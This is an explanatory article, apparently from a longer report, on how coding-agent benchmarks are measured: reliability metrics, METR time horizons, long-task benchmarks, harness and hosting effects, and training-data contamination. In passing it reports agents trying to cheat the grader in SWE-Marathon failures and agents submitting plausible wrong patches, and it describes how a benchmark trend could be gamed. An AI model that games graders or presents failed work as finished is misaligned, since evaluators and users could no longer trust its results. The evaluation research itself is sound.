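Two Toolathlon failures show how an agent can go wrong without any tool reporting an error. In one task, the agent had to compare two versions of an online shop by their conversion rates. The untrained Qwen model divided clicks by store views, although the store view comes after the click, and got rates above 100 per cent. In another task, which required calculating yearly growth from a spreadsheet, it treated cells containing formulas as missing data and discarded numbers the report needed. Both mistakes were easy to fix, but the agent first had to notice that its numbers made no sense.

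### Once in *k* attempts, or every time

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at the same task. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent:

- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, *p*^*k*

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so testers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6.

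The two measures can distinguish between agents with identical pass rates. For example, Agent A might have an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 80 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which agent is more useful depends on how easily the user can check the work. If a good set of tests already exists, A is better because the user can rerun it until the tests pass. If the result goes straight to a customer, B is usually better because its owner can learn which tasks it can't do and give those to someone else, while A might fail on any task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure matches how the agent will be used.

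Most headline scores are still pass@1, which doesn't distinguish A from B. An exception is Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard (2026), which shows pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 side by side.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that reliability needs its own measurements, as it has in aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 clean tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and work with files. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and the names of tool functions, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

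Their 12 measures fall into four groups.

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result through similar actions at a similar cost. Whether a model succeeded at a given task still varied too much from run to run in every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models coped with faulty tools and new data formats, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.
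- Predictability is whether an agent's confidence tells the user anything. In newer models the average confidence is closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, though, they haven't become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks the rules and how much harm it does. Newer models break fewer rules. The team leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

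Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

The consistency measure is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Agent B from the table would score 1. Agent A would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs, but about 0.49 on average over five, because a few runs often have the same outcome by chance.

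An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1. This matters for the study's surprising finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. That may be right, but a weak model could also look consistent because it never solves the hard tasks.

None of the 15 models has open weights, and the team used only one harness for each benchmark. The study gives people choosing an open coding model a good way to test reliability, but it has no results for open models.

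### Wrong the same way five times

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), a study of coding agents, does include an open model. Its author works at Snowflake and isn't the Mehta who worked on the Qwen experiment. The study ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five Python projects, using the mini-SWE-agent harness. It recorded whether the agent submitted a patch and whether the patch passed the hidden tests.

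| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Benchmarks don't give credit for merely submitting something, so the gap between the first two columns won't mislead readers of a normal leaderboard. The gap matters more to a company that runs agents every day, because it rarely has a hidden test for each fix and may only see that the agent finished and returned a patch.

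The last column shows what Mehta calls silent semantic failure, in which the agent returns a plausible but wrong patch every time. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy converted certain arrays to another type without warning, and the right fix was to remove the conversion, a four-line change. In each of five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it, taking 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

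Gemini's failures were often easier to spot. In all five runs of a task in the plotting library matplotlib, it repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit and never edited a file. These runs wasted money, but without any edits they couldn't be mistaken for finished repairs. The other two leading models solved the task every time.

These agents were much more like Agent B than Agent A. Claude solved 27 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, so its pass^5 was 54 per cent. An agent with the same pass rate but an equal chance on every task would have managed about 12 per cent. GPT-5 solved 31 tasks at least once, so its pass@5 was 62 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if it had had an equal chance on every task. Extra attempts therefore help less than the simple formula predicts, and agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right.

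Mehta thinks the agents settle on one misreading of the issue and then repeat the same wrong fix. The Astropy case fits this explanation. The statistical evidence is weaker, because the study compares the wrong patches with patches for different tasks, and two patches for the same task will naturally have more in common. GPT-5's patches were about as similar to each other on the silently failed tasks (0.27 on a scale up to 1) as on all tasks (0.29). Faulty tests may also have caused some of the failures. Eight of the tasks were never solved by any model, and OpenAI abandoned this benchmark partly because of faulty tests.

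Two simple remedies barely changed the scores. When the harness prompted the agent to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, Claude's score went from 65.2 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, it scored 44.0.

The study also tested whether agents leave code alone when the bug has already been fixed. On ten tasks, Mehta applied the gold patch before the run and gave the agent the original bug report, which was now out of date. The right response was to check, find the bug gone and submit nothing. GPT-5 left the code alone in 40 per cent of its runs, and the other models rarely did. Ordinary SWE-bench tasks can't reveal this weakness, because they all contain a real bug.

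### METR's time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so a score of 60 per cent means little to someone who doesn't know the benchmark. METR tries to express an agent's ability in a more familiar unit, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people.

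METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no good timings and uses expert estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

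1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply the curve falls.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon, *h*, of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives these figures from METR's report. The horizon is always shorter at higher reliability, but the simple model of compounding errors predicts a smaller gap. If the risk of a fatal error were constant for each minute of human work, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon would have been about 44 minutes.

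The actual curve is flatter because tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. It also failed some much shorter tasks, so task length has to fall a long way before its predicted success rate reaches 80 per cent. If the same curve held up to 99 per cent, the 99 per cent horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report that horizon. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

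The tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days under the old suite. But Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

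Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check may therefore not carry over to work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

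The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small gain in ability can raise the estimate a lot.

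Uncertainty about how long tasks take people also affects the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

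There is also a risk that developers train for the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' scores at the time, so one or two more successes would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, and companies could easily collect many similar tasks to train on.

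Time horizons are of limited use for choosing an open model. METR measured several open models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but all the models it added between December 2025 and May 2026 were closed. To test an open model, METR first has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copies of METR's private tasks.

### Tasks that take hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 tasks, but each would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The tasks include writing a C compiler in Rust, moving the server-management system Kubernetes from Go to Rust, and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The agent gets 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task.

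Most tasks include some visible tests, because engineers normally get feedback while they work, but stricter hidden tests decide the score. The compiler has to match an established compiler's behaviour in 896 tests. On the Slack task and three others that copy well-known products, a second agent also tests the finished program by using its graphical interface. The run gets the lower of the two scores, so a program that handles its data perfectly still fails if its buttons don't work.

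The team tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Every combination solved less than 30 per cent. In a talk about the benchmark, Desai said the best result at that point was 26 per cent. Moonshot's July figures are higher, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 40 per cent, and the public leaderboard has changed since the talk.

Small differences in SWE-Marathon scores mean little. By the formula for repeated attempts, a score of 26 per cent on its 20 tasks has a margin of between 9 and 19 points. In Moonshot's figures, GLM-5.2 scores 13 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores 14, a difference of a single run if each model had five attempts per task. Their near-tie is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good at long projects.

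The trajectories are more informative than the scores. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs from half of the tasks. In 42 per cent, the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31 per cent it ran out of time, in 15 per cent it tried to cheat the grader, and in 8 per cent it stopped too early. In the remaining 4 per cent, the main problem was poor checking. Nearly all the failed runs showed some sign of inadequate checking, but an agent that submits faulty work has almost by definition not checked it well enough.

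The agents' commands are better evidence of trouble with state. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32 per cent of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same run, and one agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Claude Code had the lowest repetition rate, at 4 per cent. Its runs with the least back-to-back repetition passed 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for those with the most. For the open model Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot's own harness, the figures were 10.3 per cent and zero. Repetition may be a result of failure as much as a cause, since an agent that can't solve a task has more time to repeat itself.

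Long runs also make it harder for a model to keep track of earlier work. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the longest 877 million, far more than any model can take in at once. The models wrote only about 0.5 per cent of this text. Most of the rest was earlier material that the harness resends with each request. When the history grows too long, Terminus 2 replaces it with a summary. None of the 71 scored runs in which this happened passed, compared with 8.9 per cent of runs without a summary. However, harder tasks produce longer runs, so the summaries may not have caused the failures.

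Some of the timeouts may result from the rules of the test, because the agents don't know how long they have and so can't skip the finishing touches when time is short. Running the whole benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars, which limits how many outsiders can repeat it with a new open model.

Pass-or-fail scoring loses more information as tasks get longer, because an agent can do a week's worth of good work and still get zero. FrontierSWE gives partial credit instead. Its second version, from September 2026, allows up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks and scores every run from 0 to 100 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to rebuild the version-control program git in the language Zig.

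Even these projects end when the agent submits its work, so the agent never has to build on its own poor design. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each of the 69 tasks is a series of large requests, and every request after the first starts from the code the agent wrote for the earlier ones. A shortcut that passes the first round of tests can therefore make the second request harder, as it can for a programmer who maintains the same product for years.

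## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

The Terminus 2 harness made summaries during long SWE-Marathon runs, and another harness would have handled the same runs differently. An agent benchmark therefore scores a model and its harness together, even when the leaderboard lists only the model.

### What the harness decides

Harnesses in everyday use differ a lot. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three of them: mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source product OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step. OpenCode sends about 7,000 and Claude Code 16,600, partly because they have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

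Harnesses also react differently when something goes wrong. If the history grows too long for the model, Claude Code and OpenCode compress it and carry on, while mini-SWE-agent ends the run. If a single response hits the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. A harness has rules for malformed commands, which usually use up one of the agent's steps. Whoever runs the test also sets limits on steps, time and computing resources.

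### Qwen3.8-27B in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran four models in all three harnesses on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 45 hardest. The agents had no internet access. The table shows pass rates in per cent, averaged where there was more than one run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 69.7 | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
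| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 83.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads Qwen3.8-27B by 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 13.5 in OpenCode. The lead in OpenCode would probably affect a buyer's choice, though the one in mini-SWE-agent might not.

Most of that change comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 9 points lower in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The 90 per cent interval runs from 6 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Liu and Han suspect that the limit on response length is the cause. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended because a response hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs, but only one run ended that way, because it prompted the model to continue.

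Those 34 runs are 7.6 per cent of the tasks, nearly the whole gap, but the model would not have solved all of them with a higher limit. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had hit the length limit and ran each one twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, or six or seven extra tasks per run. That is about 1.5 points on the full set, and the increase could be chance (p = 0.076). The length limit probably explains part of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

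A model can also score higher in OpenCode than in another harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in each of two OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in two mini-SWE-agent runs.

### Harness effects and ordinary luck

A single run in each of two harnesses can't show whether the harness caused a difference in score, because scores also differ between runs in the same harness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that an unchanged agent's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

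Liu and Han therefore repeated many of their runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and switching the harness changed the same share. Switching the model changed 26 per cent. They estimate that comparing two single runs on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more. Zhipu advertises that its own model scores 2.4 points higher in its ZCode harness than in Claude Code.

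The same problem affects a result from Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks. Six open models had 28 solves in total in Claude Code and 26 in Terminus 2, but only 9 per cent of the solves occurred in both. The team concludes that weaker models are "more at the harness's mercy". But when models rarely solve anything, their solves might overlap just as little between two runs in the same harness, and the team did not report that comparison.

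Other studies have found gaps too large to be luck. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants as coding harnesses on 350 tasks. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored between 62.9 and 73.1 per cent across seven harnesses. Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3.6-flash scored 38.5 per cent in GenericAgent and 62.8 per cent in Hermes Agent. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, the gap between two harnesses reached 44 points.

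A large gap can also come from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues first connected the OpenClaw harness to their tasks with a minimal adapter, GLM 5.1 scored 19.3 per cent, and the grader could not apply 69 per cent of the patches to the code. With a full adapter, the model scored 71.2 per cent.

Strong models seem to depend less on the harness, though the evidence is mixed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same codebase. GLM-5.3-Flash scored up to 29 points lower in harnesses with more tools than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke working features more often. Scores for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points in two of the three other harnesses. Kimi K3 is also open, so open weights alone don't make a model sensitive to the harness. GLM-5.3-Flash's results were also steadier in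 Liu and Han's runs on the 45 hardest tasks, where it solved between 18 and 22 in all three harnesses.

micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked at results that the finance-software company Ramp had published for 13 models, each in its own harness and in a generic one. The largest loss in the generic harness was 9.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Models with higher general test scores tended to lose less, but those scores explained only 30 per cent of the variation.

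A harness's average score over many models can hide poor results with one of them. In *ShellBench*, Ewington-Pitsos (2026) ran 12 models on everyday computer tasks, and the five harnesses all averaged between 42.9 and 45.2 per cent. But on similar tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of 77 in OpenAI's Codex and only 10 in Qwen Code.

GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were 21 points apart on DeepSWE in Moonshot's figures. Different harnesses might account for a few of those points, but they could explain most of the gap only if GLM-5.2 had been run in a harness that suited it unusually badly.

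Harnesses often affect token use and cost far more than scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved.

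### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis designed its Coding Agent Index around these pairs. It describes each leaderboard row as "an agent variant, not a model", so the same model can appear several times with different harnesses or reasoning settings. Version 2.1, from November 2026, weights three tests equally.

| Part | Tasks | What the agent does | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
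| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132, private | Changes real open-source projects | Zero if it fails an essential check, otherwise 70 to 100 per cent |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes command-line jobs | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about a codebase | Pass only if every rubric item passes |

The sampling margin for an index score can be as large as 6 points because a third of the weight comes from only 66 tasks. Paired comparisons between two harnesses are more precise.

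Artificial Analysis compares harnesses by holding the model fixed and changing the software around it. It uses one open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and one closed model, GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort. Each harness runs with its default settings unless its developer or Zhipu has published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash. Artificial Analysis hosts GLM-5.3-Flash, so most harnesses use the same copy of the weights. The exception is Devin CLI, which runs both models on the servers of its developer, Cognition, so a difference between Devin and the others could come from the hosting.

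Index scores are hard to compare over time because the index has had eight versions since May 2026. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised all three original tests, so a score from the summer can't be compared with one from November.

### Memory and time limits

Even with the same model and harness, the computer running the test can affect the score. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task has a recommended amount of processing power and memory, but testers can enforce it in different ways. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how its engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings after their scores didn't match the official leaderboard.

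In the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended resources, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8 per cent of attempts. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent, but the score hardly changed because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Without any limit, the error rate fell further, to 0.5 per cent, and the score rose by almost 4 more points. The score differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings.

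So extra memory first made the test more reliable and then made it easier. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some coding models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other coding models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory and can work under the same limit.

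On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, because the tasks need less memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. The company has not rigorously tested models from other companies. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

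Time limits can also hide finished work. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) examined 81 runs that hit the time limit and found that 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests.

Time limits can hurt open models more because these models often run on slower servers. To set the limits for Harbor-Index, the Terminal-Bench team ran closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and allowed 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as the fastest one took, or three hours if all of them failed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini ran out of time on about 11 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 to 46 per cent for the open models. The open models took no more steps, but each step took longer. The team ran them through OpenRouter, so their scores partly reflect the speed of whichever host handled the requests. Terminal-Bench defends the limits by arguing that users want agents that are quick as well as capable. But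 slow hosting isn't the only cause of timeouts, since Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of time on 32 per cent of tasks through Anthropic's own service.

### The same weights on different hosts

Dozens of companies may host the same open model, and each has to make technical choices that affect the results:

- The host may store the weights at lower precision to save memory.
- A chat template turns the instructions, messages and tool results into one stream of text. If it differs from the template used in training, the model receives its input in an unfamiliar form.
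- A parser has to find the tool calls in the model's output and pass them on correctly.
- Decoding settings determine how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.

Any mistake a host makes in running a model looks like a weakness of the model. After users complained about Kimi K2, Moonshot AI began testing the copies hosted by other companies. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and measures how often the tool calls have the right format and how closely the host's copy agrees with Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool.

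In November 2025, five of the outside hosts formatted every tool call from the September version of Kimi K2 correctly. The company Together formatted 72 per cent correctly, and vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, formatted 76 per cent correctly. At 72 per cent, an agent that makes 50 tool calls will have 14 malformed ones on average. The agent can usually try again, but retries waste steps.

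Groq's tool calls were all valid, but its copy of the model scored only 70 per cent for agreement with Moonshot's own service on when to make them. Nebius's copy scored 51 per cent. When Moonshot compared its service with itself, the lowest score was 83 per cent.

One cause was that Kimi K2's format requires the label of every earlier tool call to begin with "functions.". Moonshot's service adds this prefix automatically. On a host that doesn't, the model can copy the wrong format and produce labels that the parser can't read. Moonshot also asked hosts to update their software and to block any token that would break the required format.

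Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in showing that its own service is best, but it published the test script and half of the requests so that others can check the results. The figures are a year old, and hosts may have fixed the faults since.

The problem extended beyond tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Its newer verifier includes a full SWE-bench test and long mathematics problems, which can reveal damage from low precision that short answers don't. Running all the tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

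Outside testers often can't tell exactly what they tested. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used hosted open models for 584 runs of a single machine-learning task. They fixed the harness versions and model names, but the hosts could change the software behind a name at any time. The choice of host and harness also changed the price. They estimated from list prices that the same job on the same hosted model cost $0.08 a run in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. The difference was largely because the host reused much less of Claude Code's earlier input from its cache.

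### One harness for all, or each model in its own?

Evaluators disagree about how to make a comparison fair. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model in Terminus 2 instead of the developers' own harnesses, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Every model gets the same tools, instructions and limits, so a laboratory can't raise its score by building a better harness. Artificial Analysis also uses one harness for every model in its general index. It recently switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, according to a notice that The Code reposted.

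Others point out that nobody has to use a model in a harness that doesn't suit it. Jarmak writes that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Developers also train models with particular tools and formats, and Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another. Some specialists make a similar objection to the US government's simple setup for testing open models.

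Using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them. Terminus 2 requires models to write each command in JSON, a strict text format, and in Harbor-Index it rejected at least one badly formatted command in 7.3 per cent of the open models' runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made this mistake. Terminus 2 also can't show images to the model. The two harnesses had different results on 13 tasks that required reading an image, and the other harness did better on 12 of them.

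For the strongest closed models, the choice of harness often makes little difference. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent in Claude Code and 80.5 in Terminus 2, each with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Arjmandi compared the makers' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

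Testing models in one shared harness shows which model does best with a given set of tools, which helps a company choose a model for a harness it has already built. Testing each model in its preferred harness shows what a customer would get from the finished product, but it can't show whether the result is due to the model or the harness.

Open models complicate the second method because they often have no single preferred harness. The Qwen Team generated training runs in six harnesses, and people use GLM models in Claude Code and OpenCode as well as in Zhipu's own ZCode. A maker's score shows what a careful user might achieve by copying the maker's setup. For anyone with a different setup, a range is more useful than either kind of single score. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, solves about 70 to 79 per cent of those 445 tasks, depending on the harness.

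## Have the models already seen the answers?

The 445 tasks on which Qwen3.8-27B scored 70 to 79 per cent all come from SWE-bench Verified, and their solutions have been on GitHub for years. Language models learn to program largely from public code, so a model may have been trained on a task or its solution. This is called contamination, and changing the harness does not remove it.

### How the answers get into training data

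If the calendar bug were real, the bug report, discussion, fix and tests would all be on public web pages. The fix would also be in every later version of the library, and the release notes would probably mention it. Once somebody turned the bug into a benchmark task, the benchmark's files and published records of agents solving the task would contain more copies.

Developers of code models usually collect recent versions of each repository, because old code teaches a model to use functions that no longer exist. Recent versions already contain the fixes that bug-fixing benchmarks ask for. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, for the repositories used in six of these benchmarks and found over 85 per cent of them. More than half of the fixes were still present in those projects' later code.

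Exposure can help a model in several ways:

- Verbatim recall: the model can write out the fix and hardly needs to diagnose the bug.
- Partial knowledge: the model remembers a detail, such as the name of a new function, that the issue leaves out but the hidden tests require. On a clearly described task this is worth little. On a vague one it can decide the result.
- Familiarity: the model knows the project's layout and habits but not the particular fix.

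A programmer who has worked on Django for years also benefits from familiarity, which is useful to anyone who wants help with Django. Familiarity becomes a problem when a company uses the score to predict how well a model will do on its own private code.

### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from Django's release notes, that such a parameter was added "around 4.1 or 4.2", along with the observation that the code it was given was a development version of 4.1. If recall explained all 31 passes, it would be worth about 6 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, but OpenAI does not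 say that it did.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in the benchmark to see what they had memorized. GPT-5 questioned each model. It had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out memorized details. It could change its approach after each answer, rewrite the other model's instructions and even write the opening words of the reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information came out each time, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

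Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and a request to recite the task and its patch. It produced the corrected pattern for checking Django usernames, along with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from another Django issue, about a database query that shouldn't happen when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines of code the gold patch adds. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code the fix removed.

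The Claude example is weaker evidence than the Gemini one, because the question described the change and the quoted lines come from the old code. A model that had memorized an old copy of Astropy could have reproduced those lines without seeing the fix.

A model can also remember a fix and still apply it incorrectly. GPT-5.2 put its two lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so the patch would have rejected some valid logins. The Astropy issue appears to be the one that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from the same family as the model OpenAI questioned, got wrong in all five of Mehta's runs.

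The probe shows that each of the three models had seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks were affected or how many points the exposure added, and it didn't probe any open models. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases of exposure on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch, so persistent questioning doesn't extract a perfect answer from every public benchmark.

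### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used a simpler test. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see the code or even a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

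This is weaker evidence that the models have seen the answers than it sounds, because some issues mention the file, and a model that knows scikit-learn well can often guess which file contains a feature. The researchers therefore separated out the issues with no file path or import statement, and repeated the test on three other sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the filtered issues.

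| Source of the tasks | o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 59 |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 63 | 57 |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 50 | 39 |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 47 | 37 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the twelve SWE-bench repositories. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the old and the newer issues of the same projects, and scores fall only about two points further on other projects. Another possible reason for the decline is that projects move and rename files, and a model's training data can't include the location of a file that didn't exist when training ended.

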